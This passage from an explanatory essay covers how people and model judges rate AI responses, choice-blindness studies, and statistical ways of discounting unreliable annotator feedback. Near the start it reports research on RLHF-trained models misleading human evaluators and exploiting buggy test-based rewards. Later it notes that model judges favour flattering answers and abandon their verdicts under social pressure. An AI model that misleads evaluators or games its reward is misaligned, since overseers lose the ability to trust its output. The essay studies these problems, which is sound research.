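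Raters here use confidence as a proxy for accuracy, much as donors who couldn't judge cost-effectiveness used low overhead. Chen and colleagues found that people perceive longer answers as more factual, which suggests that length can also serve as a proxy for accuracy. Both results are consistent with evaluability, but neither study tested it.

A related worry is that training will exploit these proxies. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three to ten minutes to decide whether a model's output was correct, on either questions about long passages or programming problems. They reported that RLHF made the models more convincing without making them more correct. The rate at which people accepted wrong outputs rose by about 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs.

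*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* became a standard citation for the danger of training on human approval, but its evidence is now in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and easy for a model to exploit. They fixed the bugs in one of the experiments, reran it and found no evidence for the original claim.

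The programming experiment was also an odd test of human feedback because, as Chandna and colleagues point out, its reward came from passing the two easiest tests for each problem, not from people's judgments. A model could therefore learn to write programs that passed easy tests and failed harder ones without persuading anyone during training. Lang and colleagues' theorem about hidden errors doesn't depend on this experiment, so the theoretical argument is unaffected. But the figures of 24 and 18 points are no longer a good guide to how much ordinary RLHF misleads people.

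### Finding out what feedback rewards

Studies of assertiveness or length start with a feature that researchers already suspect. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, developed a method that finds the features automatically. It uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a small neural network that describes each item in a dataset with a few features from a longer list. The method works as follows:

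1. A language model turns each response into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Subtracting one embedding from the other represents how two responses differ.
2. The sparse autoencoder learns 32 features that describe these differences, using about four of them for each pair.
3. Another language model reads pairs in which a feature is strong and writes a short description of it. The researchers keep the description only if it predicts where the feature occurs in other pairs.
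4. A regression estimates how much each feature changes a response's chance of winning, holding length constant.

Movva and colleagues applied this to seven datasets. The features captured about two thirds of the improvement over chance that a full reward model achieved in predicting people's choices. These are some of the features they found:

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate |
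|---|---|---|
| LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19% |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31% |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's dataset) | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14% |
| Reddit | Gives a definite, unqualified answer | +8% |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions instead of staying neutral | −8% |

Preferences for assertiveness differed across the datasets in the table. Annotators in Anthropic's dataset disliked uncertainty and Reddit users liked definite answers, but participants in PRISM, who often discussed controversial topics, disliked definite opinions. People may like confidence about facts more than confidence about politics or religion.

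The preference for headings and lists is consistent with evaluability, because anyone can see formatting at a glance. But people may also find formatted answers easier to use. And responses need not be hard to judge for a user to vote against a refusal, since the user presumably wanted an answer. When Movva and colleagues relabeled harmful examples of this kind, a model's score on a safety test rose by 37% with no loss in general performance.

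The method can't show whether people judge responses by formatting or confidence instead of accuracy. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and programming questions, partly because embeddings are unlikely to represent whether an answer is correct. The features are also only correlated with people's choices and may not have caused them.

Ratings of AI responses can only measure how much people care about an attribute if the responses differ on it. Participants in two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, received the same instructions to start conversations about values. The responses in PRISM differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer, while those in Community Alignment differed more in content, such as how much they emphasized the environment. A developer interested in a particular attribute can check for such differences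 before paying anyone to judge the responses.

### Inattention and lack of expertise

Suppose three people each choose a confident response that contains a false date. One skimmed it, and another read it carefully but didn't know the right date. The third knew that about one in ten of the system's claims was false, but didn't know whether that was good or bad for an AI system. Only the third has an evaluability problem in Hsee's sense.

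Pointing out the false date would help the first two raters. More time or better pay might help the rater who skimmed, but not the one who lacked the knowledge. Telling raters the usual error rate should affect only the third. Researchers could therefore separate the explanations by giving each kind of help to a different group, but the studies of AI feedback have not done so.

Inattention and lack of expertise explain the results on assertiveness at least as well as evaluability does. Both could also explain the results of an experiment that gave people at most ten minutes to check a program. Song and colleagues' translators were professionals, so lack of expertise is a less likely explanation there, but seeing two translations may have made them read more carefully.

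Some raters may also have no preference to report. In the PRISM data, Ghafouri and colleagues found that identical content received ratings across the whole scale. Raters may have had no opinion about a routine greeting and picked a number anyway, or they may have used the scale differently from one another. More information might not change the ratings of people who have no preference.

### Choice blindness

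*Choice blindness* experiments are relevant to how well annotators keep track of their own choices. In these experiments, a researcher secretly swaps a person's choice for the option they rejected and sees whether they notice. In the original 2005 experiment, people chose between photographs of faces and immediately noticed only 13% of the swaps.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried this with AI feedback. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of responses. After some of the choices, they saw a new page with one response labeled as their choice and had to explain why it was better. Four times per person, the page showed the response they had rejected. People failed to object in 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four.

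Their explanations show that they had not all forgotten what they chose:

| What the explanation was based on | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| The person said the response was not their choice | 9% |
| Details of the response they had originally chosen | 34.5% |
| Details of the swapped response | 21% |
| Vague praise that could fit either response | 35.5% |

About a third of the explanations described the original choice, even though a different response was on the screen. The people who wrote these may have been working from memory without rereading. Only about a fifth of the explanations clearly defended the response the person had rejected. Wu used language models to classify the explanations and checked the classifications by hand.

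The experiment shows that participants monitored their choices weakly, which is different from low evaluability. A person might correctly judge that one response is more accurate, click on it, and then trust the next page without reading it closely. Another might have no idea which response is more accurate but remember exactly which one they picked. Swaps might be easier to miss when the responses are hard to compare, but Wu didn't test whether information that made the responses easier to judge would help people notice swaps, so the result applies to evaluability only by analogy.

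The result also doesn't show that annotators' recorded choices are wrong, since a labeling site saves each choice when the annotator clicks and doesn't normally swap it afterward. It is a bigger problem for asking annotators to explain their choices, because people can give a plausible reason for a choice they never made.

Wu also tested how reward models would perform if many recorded choices were wrong. He trained small reward models on Anthropic's dataset after randomly reversing some of the labels, then measured their accuracy on comparisons with the original labels. For the smaller of two models, accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of the labels reversed, 2.5 points with 20%, and 4.5 points with 30%. It fell to chance, a drop of 17.4 points, only at 50%, where the labels contain no information.

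The Bradley-Terry model explains why accuracy holds up so well. If a share *p* of people prefer response A and a share *s* of the labels are reversed at random, the share of labels that favor A becomes:

p × (1 − s) + (1 − p) × s

With p = 0.73 and s = 0.3, this is about 0.59. Response A still wins more than half the time, so a model that learns from enough of these labels will rank the two responses correctly. But the fitted difference in reward falls from about 1 to 0.37. Accuracy depends only on the order of the rewards, so it can stay high while the differences between them shrink. In Wu's experiment, the average difference halved at about 16% wrong labels for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one.

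Low evaluability should produce systematic errors rather than random ones, because annotators who can't judge accuracy will favor whatever they can judge. As with the air purifiers, testing on held-back judgments would not expose this. Wu's experiment hints at how much the pattern of errors matters. The reward models did much worse when he reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs that were hardest to tell apart than when he reversed the easiest 30%.

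### Model judges in place of people

Developers increasingly have language models judge responses, because models are cheaper and faster than people. The evidence so far gives little reason to think that this solves the problem, although a model that has read a lot of text might know more than an annotator about what a typical response is like.

When models rate responses one at a time, their scores cluster near the top of the scale. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 model judges on 5,000 prompts using a 1-to-10 scale. The better response in a pair usually scored above 8, and the worse one only slightly lower. These scores resemble the flat ratings that students gave Jane's exam scores when they knew nothing about the distribution. This is only an analogy, since the models may have learned to give high scores for other reasons.

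Showing a model judge two responses can make other problems worse, such as bias toward style. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) used responses that followed instructions equally well but differed in style. Model judges favored the assertive, wordy or flattering ones, and style changed their verdicts more often when they compared responses than when they rated them one at a time. *The Comparative Trap* (2024) also found that comparison amplifies models' superficial preferences.

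Hsee's theory doesn't predict this, because style is easy to judge even in a single response. If people behave as these models do, a side-by-side format could lead raters to give more weight to confidence as well as accuracy. The experiments on models don't show whether people behave this way.

Models also differ from people in which qualities they judge well. In *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026), model judges of research proposals came closest to human reviewers on detail and clarity, and were further from them on novelty and feasibility. Some models gave scores close to the human average but ranked the proposals differently, which a developer who checked only the average scores would have missed.

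Bakshi and colleagues also asked five models to judge the 24 pairs of charts repeatedly. The four strongest were more consistent than the ten people on at least 21 of the pairs. Bakshi and colleagues interpret this as models reducing real human disagreement to a single verdict. But one person asked ten times would probably also be more consistent than a group. The study is therefore better evidence that one model can't replace a panel than that a model is overconfident compared with a single annotator.

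Wu gave fifteen model judges a version of the choice blindness test, calmly telling each model that it had chosen the response it had rejected. Nine almost never accepted the false claim, while the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time. Some seemed to catch the error by rereading their own explanations. When Wu had the models answer without giving reasons, acceptance rose significantly in four of the fifteen, in one case from 1.5% to 51.7%.

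Social pressure had a much larger effect. When Wu correctly stated a model's choice but said that the other response was much better, the typical model switched 91% of the time. The version without social pressure mostly tests whether a model can find its earlier answer in the conversation, and the version with it tests whether the model will stand by that answer, but neither tests whether the model can judge accuracy.

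*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) found that models' preferences depend on how the question is asked, and recommends checking them against human judgments where possible. It adds that people are inconsistent too, so what matters is whether a model is worse than the people it replaces. Checking against human judgments is least informative for attributes that people struggle to judge. If a model and an annotator disagree about which of two responses is more accurate, the model may be wrong, or the annotator may have missed an error that the model detected.

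## Deciding which reports to discount

Suppose people who read one chatbot answer at a time rate warm but slightly vague answers higher, while people who see two answers together prefer drier, more precise ones. A developer with both sets of judgments needs a reason to think one set is closer to what people want before discounting the other.

### Which way of asking counts

The usual argument for joint evaluation is that people know more when they see both options. Hsee and colleagues think joint evaluation is better in most cases, and point to the ice cream and dinnerware experiments, where comparison led people to the plainly better option. They also cite a 1993 study by Frisch and Jones, who asked people about one decision that had turned out very well and one that had turned out very badly. The biggest difference was that people had considered alternatives when making the good decisions.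 But the study relied on memory, and people may remember a bad decision as hastier than it was.

The argument for separate evaluation is that people live with most things one at a time. Hsee and colleagues imagine a shop with two pairs of loudspeakers at the same price. One pair looks better and the other sounds slightly better. A shopper who compares them will notice the difference in sound and may buy the uglier pair. At home, the owner has no other pair to listen to and won't notice the better sound, but will see the ugly speakers every day.

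Hsee and Zhang (2004), in *Distinction Bias*, argue that people who compare options tend to overestimate how much the difference will affect their happiness once they have only one of them. They call this error *distinction bias*. In one experiment, 249 students imagined that they had written a book of poems and were selling it on campus. Some compared four possible sales figures and predicted how happy each would make them. Others considered only one figure. These were the average ratings, from 1 (extremely unhappy) to 9 (extremely happy):

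| Copies sold | Students who compared all four | Students who considered one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.66 | 2.18 |
| 80 | 3.34 | 7.14 |
| 160 | 6.26 | 7.57 |
| 240 | 8.54 | 7.86 |

Students who compared the sales figures rated 240 sales 5.2 points higher than 80, but the difference was only 0.7 points among students who each saw one figure. Comparison didn't exaggerate the difference between no sales and 80. Hsee and Zhang argue that anyone can tell that selling nothing is bad, while 80 sales feels like a success if nobody mentions 240. When they replaced the sales figures with a professor's grade for the book, the two groups gave almost the same ratings, because students can judge a grade without seeing others.

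Another experiment tested whether the bias leads to bad choices. Hsee and Zhang let some students at a Chinese university choose between writing about a failure in their lives while eating a 15-gram chocolate and writing about a success while eating a 5-gram one. About 65% chose the failure and the larger chocolate. Other students received one of the two combinations without knowing about the other. Among them, those who wrote about a success were much happier (2.41 against −0.71 on a scale from −4 to 4), and the larger chocolate gave no more pleasure than the smaller one.

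Some of the students chose for others, knowing the others would never learn of the alternative. They favored the larger chocolate just as often. Annotators are in a similar position when they compare two responses for users who will read only one.

The evidence for distinction bias is mixed. In *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*, Anvari, Olsen and colleagues (2021) repeated two of the original experiments with 824 online participants. They replicated the poetry result, but the other experiment, in which people worked through lists of 10 or 25 pleasant or unpleasant words, did not consistently support the bias. The team did not repeat the chocolate experiment, so the best evidence that distinction bias leads people to choose badly still comes from the original researchers.

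Happiness is also the wrong standard for some attributes. Hsee and colleagues limit the loudspeaker argument to purchases that people make mainly for the experience. A patient may be equally pleased with two answers about a medicine, one of which gives a dangerous dose. The difference matters even if the patient doesn't notice it while reading. The case for relying on separate evaluation is therefore stronger for an attribute like tone, which matters only through its effect on the reader, than for accuracy.

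The legal scholar Cass Sunstein concludes in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A* (2018) that neither separate nor joint evaluation is reliable in general. People who see one option may ignore an important feature because they can't judge it, while people who see two may give too much weight to a difference that hardly affects their lives, or that stands out only because of the particular pair. A manipulator can exploit either mode, by hiding the alternatives or by choosing one that makes the preferred option look better. Sunstein thinks the right mode depends on the goal, which might be to help consumers, prevent discrimination or deter wrongdoing. Considering the full range of options would often be better than either mode, but it is seldom practical.

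### When a person's choices conflict

Economists have a similar problem when someone's choices depend on circumstances that shouldn't matter, such as an irrelevant number they have just seen. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) proposes a cautious rule, roughly that one option is better for a person than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available.

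Suppose one student's prices for the music dictionaries matched the group averages, so that they would pay up to $24 for dictionary A when they saw it alone and up to $19 when they saw it beside B. They would buy A below $19 in both situations and refuse it above $24 in both, so the rule puts its value to them between $19 and $24. The rule gives no answer at $22, because they would buy A at that price only when they saw it alone. The same reasoning puts the value of B between $20 and $27. These ranges overlap, so the prices don't settle which dictionary is better for the student.

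Bernheim and Rangel prove that, under weak assumptions, the rule's rankings never form a cycle, and that no other rule can rank more options without overruling some of the person's choices. The rule would also preserve much of what is stable in people's answers. For example, if a student always chose a keyboard over a trackball, regardless of the number they had just seen, the rule would rank the keyboard higher even if the prices varied widely.

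However, the rule may rank very few options if people's choices often conflict. Bernheim and Rangel let analysts set aside choices that people make when they are confused or manipulated, but analysts can then disagree again about which choices to discount. One analyst could exclude the prices from students who saw a single dictionary, because those students couldn't judge the number of entries. Another could exclude the side-by-side prices, because the contrast exaggerated the importance of that number. Bernheim and Rangel discuss a similar case in which a person plans one thing and does another when the time comes. They conclude that one can't tell from the pattern of choices which decision to respect.

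Some economists try to settle such conflicts by working out what the person would choose if they made no mistakes. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden object in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016) that this approach treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. In one of their examples, a cafeteria customer chooses cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the display. Even with perfect information and flawless reasoning, this customer might feel like eating whichever is at the front. An economist would then have no mistake to remove and no hidden preference between cake and fruit to uncover.

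*Behavioral Welfare Economics* defends Bernheim and Rangel's rule partly because it needs no assumptions about underlying goals, which might be impossible to verify. The air purifier model does assume a hidden preference, because it gives each customer a true weight of 100 for cleaning. If a customer has no such weight, correcting their ratings will produce a number that doesn't describe any real preference.

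The objection is less serious when people lack a fact. A customer who doesn't know what 300 cubic meters an hour means can find out and then say whether it changes their mind, so nobody has to guess what an idealized version of the customer would want.

### What annotators are there to do

The reasons for discounting a report also depend on why the developer asked for it. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for annotators. They can *extend* the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider. They can supply *evidence* about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they can have *authority*, meaning some right to decide how the system behaves because they represent the public.

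Developers have differed on whether to exclude annotators who disagree with them. According to Coyne, the OpenAI researchers who trained InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences". They tended to reject annotators who agreed with them less than 75% of the time, which makes sense if annotators are there to extend the designers' judgment. Anthropic's researchers mostly let annotators decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, and didn't filter them by agreement. Coyne interprets this as treating annotators as a source of evidence.

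Each role suggests different grounds for discounting a report. The examples here are Coyne's, and the grounds follow from how Coyne describes the roles:

| Role | Example | Grounds for discounting a report |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | Should the system sound excited or neutral? | The designers would disagree with it |
| Evidence about facts | Is this medication dose correct? | The annotator lacks the relevant knowledge |
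| Evidence about a community's views | Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from popular songs? | It doesn't reflect what the annotator or the community thinks |
| Authority | Should the system take a stance on a political controversy? | The annotator misunderstood the question, or the selection was unfair |

For a question about a medical dose, the developer should use whichever format produces more correct answers, and can ignore annotators who know nothing about medicine. For a question about what a community finds offensive, a knowledgeable minority is a poor substitute for a representative group. When annotators have authority over the answer, their difficulty judging an attribute is a reason to give them better information but a weak reason to give them less say, just as democracies let people vote even if they can't tell whether a budget figure is large.

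Coyne recommends separate procedures for different qualities, since "helpfulness" alone includes matters of fact and style. Coyne also warns about developers who remove annotators they disagree with and then say that the public shaped the system. Such developers would appear to share responsibility for the result while keeping most of the control.

### What the checks can detect

Several checks can help a developer find unreliable reports:

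| Check | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ask people how well they can judge an attribute | People who know they are unsure | People who are confident but wrong |
| Vary the amount | Answers that ignore the amount | The reason people ignore it |
| Repeat an item later | Careless or random answers | Mistakes that people make the same way each time |
| Reword an item | Answers that depend on phrasing | Mistakes that both wordings produce |
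| Offer a "no opinion" option | People who will admit they have no view | People who guess, and people who have a view but skip the question |

The four-point scale that Hsee used with the programmers is an example of the first check, and the bird survey is an example of the second.

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people gave very different answers when interviewers asked them the same policy questions at a later date. He concluded that many of them had no opinion on those issues and had answered anyway. Researchers call such answers *non-attitudes*.

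Repeating items is also cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues calculate that repeating 5% of items would add $250 to a $5,000 project. They suggest showing annotators 5% to 8% of their items twice, with at least 20 others in between. Each annotator needs at least 15 to 20 repeats for a reliable estimate of their consistency.

Offering a "no opinion" option, which is meant to avoid non-attitudes, can also lose real opinions. Jon Krosnick and colleagues examined nine survey experiments in 2002 and found that people with less education, and people who put in little effort, were more likely to choose this option. Leaving it out didn't make answers less consistent over time. They concluded that some of the people who choose it have views they would report if pressed a little.

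Repeating or rewording a question can't detect low evaluability by itself. A customer who ignores the cleaning rate of every air purifier will give the same purifier the same rating twice. The students who knew nothing about how exam scores were distributed could have rated Jane near the middle of the scale every time. Their consistency would make all of them look like reliable annotators. A developer can detect the problem only by changing what people know about the attribute, as Hsee did with the compact disc players.

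Consistency checks also miss differences in what people mean. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of three annotators, one who takes "helpful" to mean informative, one emotionally supportive and one practical. Each may be perfectly consistent, yet averaging their ratings would mix three different qualities. Interviews with annotators can reveal these differences, as can statistical tests of whether a question works differently in different groups.

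### Four types of response

Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotators' responses into four types, each of which calls for a different remedy:

- A *non-attitude* comes from someone with no preference on the matter. Developers should exclude it or give it less weight.
- A *constructed preference* depends on what the annotator happens to notice. It contains some information, but developers should ask a better question.
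- A *measurement artifact* comes from a problem with the task, such as an annotator who misread it. Developers should fix the task or screen the annotators.
- A *genuine preference* reflects the annotator's values or tastes, even if they are still somewhat unsettled. Developers should train on it.

To see how these types occur in practice, they searched the PRISM dataset for pairs of similar items that the same person had scored at least 15 points apart on the 100-point scale. They found 136 such pairs among 683 candidates, or about 20%. In roughly half of them, the responses were not identical, so the person may have had a good reason to score them differently. In 44 pairs, the prompt, the response and the model were all the same.

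They classified 25 of these 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. In one of the non-attitude cases, a person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In one of the constructed-preference cases, another person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether the musician Kanye West is a good role model. They classified this case as a constructed preference because the answer could seem either balanced or evasive.

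The sample is small and includes only people who had already contradicted themselves, so it can't show how common non-attitudes are among annotators in general. The researchers also judged whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about each item. Their finding that every inconsistent rating of a greeting was a non-attitude therefore partly reflects their view that nobody has real preferences about greetings.

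Evaluability may also explain some of these cases. PRISM participants often saw several responses together, and a person could reasonably score the same greeting differently if it appeared beside three dull replies one time and three charming ones the next. A developer who wants to measure consistency should therefore repeat the alternatives as well as the response.

### Rewording and filtering

Ghafouri and colleagues tested how rewording a request affects its harm rating, using PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of various requests to an AI system from 0 to 100. Three pairs of requests were essentially the same but worded differently. In 16.7% of cases, the same person's two ratings were more than 30 points apart. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and a reworded version at 0.

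The three pairs show that wording can have different effects:

| Subject of the request | Average rating, first wording | Average rating, second wording | People whose ratings differed by more than 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding security flaws in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

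Many people changed their ratings of the app request, but the changes nearly canceled out, so a large sample would give about the same average for either wording. The average rating of the reactor request fell 15 points when the wording changed, and more annotators would not remove that difference. The study has only three pairs, so it can't show which pattern is more common. People may also reasonably disagree about whether the two versions of the reactor request are equivalent.

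The researchers then asked what would happen if developers filtered out inconsistent annotators. For this they used a different measure. They grouped the requests by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and compared how much a person's ratings varied within a theme with how much they varied across random sets of requests:

inconsistency = variance of ratings within a theme / expected variance in a random set of the same size

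A value near 1 means that a person's ratings vary as much within a theme as across unrelated requests. Annotators below the median on this measure rated requests 13 points more harmful, on average, than those above it. Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out the more inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests.

These results show that filtering can change what a system learns, but not that it makes the system's judgments more accurate. In a simulation with five annotators for each request, keeping only the more consistent half of the annotators changed the verdict on 17 requests, and keeping only the less consistent half changed it on 11. Some verdicts therefore change whichever half a developer keeps. Ghafouri and colleagues don't explain how these counts relate to the 18.6%, and they say it is still an open question whether filtering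 improves reward models.

The measure can also penalize careful judgment. Suppose two people rate five requests about self-harm, ranging from a worried parent's question to a request for dangerous instructions. One rates all five at 90. The other rates them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 as they become more dangerous. If their ratings of other requests vary by the same amount, the second person gets a higher inconsistency score because they distinguish between the requests. This could explain part of the 13-point difference, since people who treat everything in a theme as dangerous will give higher ratings on average. Repeated items don't have this problem, because the request stays the same.

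### The arithmetic of discounting

Once a developer has identified a weak report, the correction depends on whether the problem is random error or low sensitivity. *Shrinkage* is the standard correction for random error. It moves each rating toward the average by an amount that depends on its reliability, which is the share of the variation in ratings that isn't noise:

adjusted rating = average + reliability × (rating − average)

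If the average is 60 and an annotator whose ratings have a reliability of 0.5 gives a response a 90, the adjusted rating is 75. A reliability of 1 would leave the rating at 90, and a reliability of 0 would reduce it to the average. Moving ratings toward the average lowers the typical error because extreme ratings are more likely to be partly due to chance.

Shrinkage does not correct the estimated weight of an attribute that people systematically underweight. In the purifier example, the assistant learned a weight of 20 for cleaning when the true weight was 100. Shrinking that estimate halfway to zero would give 10, which is even further from 100.

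Ghafouri and colleagues suggest another way to use reliability, which is to multiply each annotator's influence on the reward model by a reliability score, so that someone with a score of 0.9 counts three times as much as someone with 0.3. This reduces the influence of careless annotators. But if every customer has a sensitivity of 0.2, any weighted average of their reports will still give cleaning a weight of about 20.

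Dividing the learned weight by the sensitivity corrects the bias, but it also divides the noise by 0.2, which makes it five times as large. Because variance is measured in squared units, the variance of the noise becomes 25 times as large:

variance after correction = original variance / sensitivity² = original variance / 0.04

The earlier example had ratings with a standard deviation of 100. This is what the correction would do to its estimates:

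| Ratings at each level | 95% range before correction | 95% range after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 to 40 | 2 to 198 |
| 5,000 | 16 to 24 | 80 to 120 |
| 20,000 | 18 to 22 | 90 to 110 |

The corrected range for 5,000 ratings is about as wide as the uncorrected range for 200, so with the correction the assistant needs about 25 times as many ratings for the same precision. The correction also moves the range so that the correct weight lies near its center.

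More ratings won't help if the developer uses the wrong sensitivity. If the true sensitivity is 0.4 and the developer divides by 0.2, the corrected weight will be twice what it should be. The correction is riskiest when sensitivity is low, because a small error then makes a large difference. Dividing by 0.1 instead of 0.2 doubles the corrected weight, but dividing by 0.8 instead of 0.9 raises it by only an eighth.

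Developers can often combine reports from two formats. Suppose the sensitivity of ratings to cleaning is 0.2 when customers see one purifier and 0.8 when they see two, and the ratings are equally noisy and equally numerous in both formats. Developers can estimate how much customers value cleaning most precisely by dividing each format's estimate by its sensitivity, then averaging the results with each weighted by the square of its sensitivity. The weights are 0.04 and 0.64, so the side-by-side reports should count 16 times as much as the single-purifier reports.

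That discount should apply only to reports about cleaning. The same customers could judge quietness well even when they saw only one purifier, so their reports about it should get full weight. A single reliability score for each annotator would discount both kinds of report equally, losing good information along with bad.

### Whose views a discount removes

Discounting reports can exclude unusual views, particularly if developers treat agreement with others as a sign of quality. An annotator who consistently objects to a joke that most people find harmless will look unreliable by that standard. Showing annotators the same item more than once is a fairer test for this person, because it compares each annotator's answers only with their own earlier ones. Coyne notes that the people a harm would affect may be better placed than others to anticipate it. If so, removing outliers could remove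 the best evidence about that harm.

Even if developers check only for self-consistency, they risk discounting reports from people whose views are hard to express. Someone who works in a second language may read a question differently on two occasions. Someone who thinks the right answer depends on the situation may imagine a different situation each time. Both may give inconsistent answers while caring about the issue as much as anyone else.

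Suppose 20 of 100 annotators find a response offensive, and a consistency filter removes 10 of them because they struggled with the wording. If it removes none of the other 80, the share who object falls from 20% to 11%. A majority vote would not show this change, because the response passes with or without the filter. Coyne recommends recording the share of annotators who object, instead of only the majority's verdict, when the aim is to learn what a community thinks.

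Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, income, politics and other measured traits did little to explain which annotators were inconsistent. This makes it less likely that a filter would remove mostly members of one demographic group. However, the PluriHarms analysis included only 97 people and can't rule out small effects. Annotators in the less consistent half also rated requests as less harmful on average, so removing them would make the system's standard stricter even if the filter affected every demographic group equally.

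Shrinkage can have a similar effect without removing anyone. If most people rate a response at 30 and one person rates it at 90, a reliability of 0.5 turns the 90 into a 60, which makes a strong objection look mild. This is sensible if the person clicked carelessly, but not if they know something the others don't. A developer can ask them to rate the response again before adjusting the score. If they give it another 90, carelessness is less likely, and the developer has more reason to find out why they disagree.

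## Questions that make attributes easier to evaluate

In Hsee's study of compact disc players, adding one sentence about the usual range of distortion removed the preference reversal. Developers can make similar changes to their own questions, but the added information may also influence people in ways the developers didn't intend.

### Reference information

The simplest change is to add a fact about the attribute. Suppose a customer is rating an air purifier that cleans 300 cubic meters an hour. The added fact could be that similar purifiers average 250, that they range from 100 to 350, or that this one would filter all the air in a small bedroom ten times an hour.

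The average and the range show how the purifier compares with other purifiers, while the bedroom example describes what it does. A customer who wants clean air mostly needs to know what the purifier does, since even the weakest one on the market might be enough for a bedroom. But the example could mislead someone buying for a large office.

The question writer must also choose which range to give. If small purifiers range from 100 to 350 and all home purifiers from 100 to 900, both ranges are true. A rate of 300 is 80% of the way up the first range but only 25% of the way up the second. If customers judge a purifier by its position in the range, moving from 300 to 350 will raise their judgment 3.2 times as much with the narrow range as with the wide one. A system that ignores the range will then learn a weight for cleaning 3.2 times as large from the narrow-range answers.

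Giving people an attribute's range makes them more sensitive to the attribute without showing how much they value each unit. It makes sense to give the range found among the options the system will choose from, and to store that range with each answer. Giving different customers different ranges would also show how much their answers depend on the range.

Annotators may also need reference information about the AI system. In their driving study, Dandekar and colleagues showed one group a video of a simulated car driving safely, another group a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing, and a third group neither video. All three groups (46 people each after exclusions) then compared pairs of new videos in which the car drove either faster or more cautiously.

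People who saw the crash favored cautious driving more than people who saw the safe drive (p = .015), although the effect was small. Neither group differed significantly from people who saw no introductory video. Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling annotators about a system's known limitations. That seems sensible, but a single crash doesn't show how often the car crashes. A crash rate would be more representative, though annotators might then need to know what rate is normal for human drivers.

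### Swing weighting

*Swing weighting* avoids the ambiguity of importance ratings by asking how much a person values the move, or *swing*, from an attribute's worst level to its best. Suppose Ana, who would pay $10 more a month for each minute off her commute, would also pay $10 more for each extra square meter of floor space. The procedure has four steps:

1. The interviewer states the worst and best level of each attribute among the available apartments.
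2. Ana imagines an apartment with the worst level of everything: a rent of $1,200, a 60-minute commute and 50 square meters. She says which attribute she would most like to move to its best level, then which she would improve second and third.
3. She gives her first choice a score of 100 and scores the other swings in proportion. A swing that is half as valuable gets 50.
4. The interviewer divides each score by the total, so that the weights add up to 1.

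The interviewer doesn't know what each swing is worth to Ana in dollars, but the table includes it to show where her scores come from:

| Attribute | Worst | Best | Worth to Ana | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commute | 60 minutes | 20 minutes | $400 | 100 | 0.57 |
| Rent | $1,200 | $1,000 | $200 | 50 | 0.29 |
| Floor space | 50 m² | 60 m² | $100 | 25 | 0.14 |

A system can then score any apartment by measuring how far it is from the worst level to the best on each attribute, multiplying that by the attribute's weight, and adding the results. An apartment with a rent of $1,150, a 25-minute commute and 56 square meters is 25% of the way on rent, 87.5% on commute and 60% on space, so it scores 0.66. One with a rent of $1,050, a 45-minute commute and 60 square meters scores 0.57. The system correctly recommends the first, which is worth $60 a month more to Ana.

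Now suppose Ana looks only at apartments within 30 minutes of work. The commute swing shrinks to 10 minutes, and her weights should change:

| Attribute | Worst | Best | Worth to Ana | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commute | 30 minutes | 20 minutes | $100 | 50 | 0.25 |
| Rent | $1,200 | $1,000 | $200 | 100 | 0.50 |
| Floor space | 50 m² | 60 m² | $100 | 50 | 0.25 |

The weight of the commute falls from 0.57 to 0.25, although Ana values each minute the same as before. Dividing each weight by its range shows that a minute of commuting counts ten times as much as a dollar of rent in both tables.

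The interviewer can also use this calculation to catch mistakes. People tend to adjust their weights too little when a range changes, so Ana might give the smaller commute swing a score of 75 instead of 50. That would imply she values a minute at $15, and the interviewer could point out the conflict with her earlier answers.

Swing weighting depends on the person understanding the levels. A customer who can't judge a cleaning rate of 300 won't be able to value a swing from 100 to 350. The scoring method also assumes that each minute matters equally and that the value of one attribute doesn't depend on the others, so it would need to change if Ana minded a long commute less in a large apartment.

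For AI responses, the method could replace the word "accuracy" with a reduction from one false claim in ten to one in a hundred. Annotators would then at least be answering the same question, but they might still need to learn how much harm the false claims do.

### Structured surveys

Gregory and colleagues argue that ordinary questions about willingness to pay make unrealistic demands on people's thinking. Someone can feel strongly about a lake without having any number in mind, in dollars or otherwise. The researchers want a survey to work like a tutorial, helping people build a monetary value as it asks for one.

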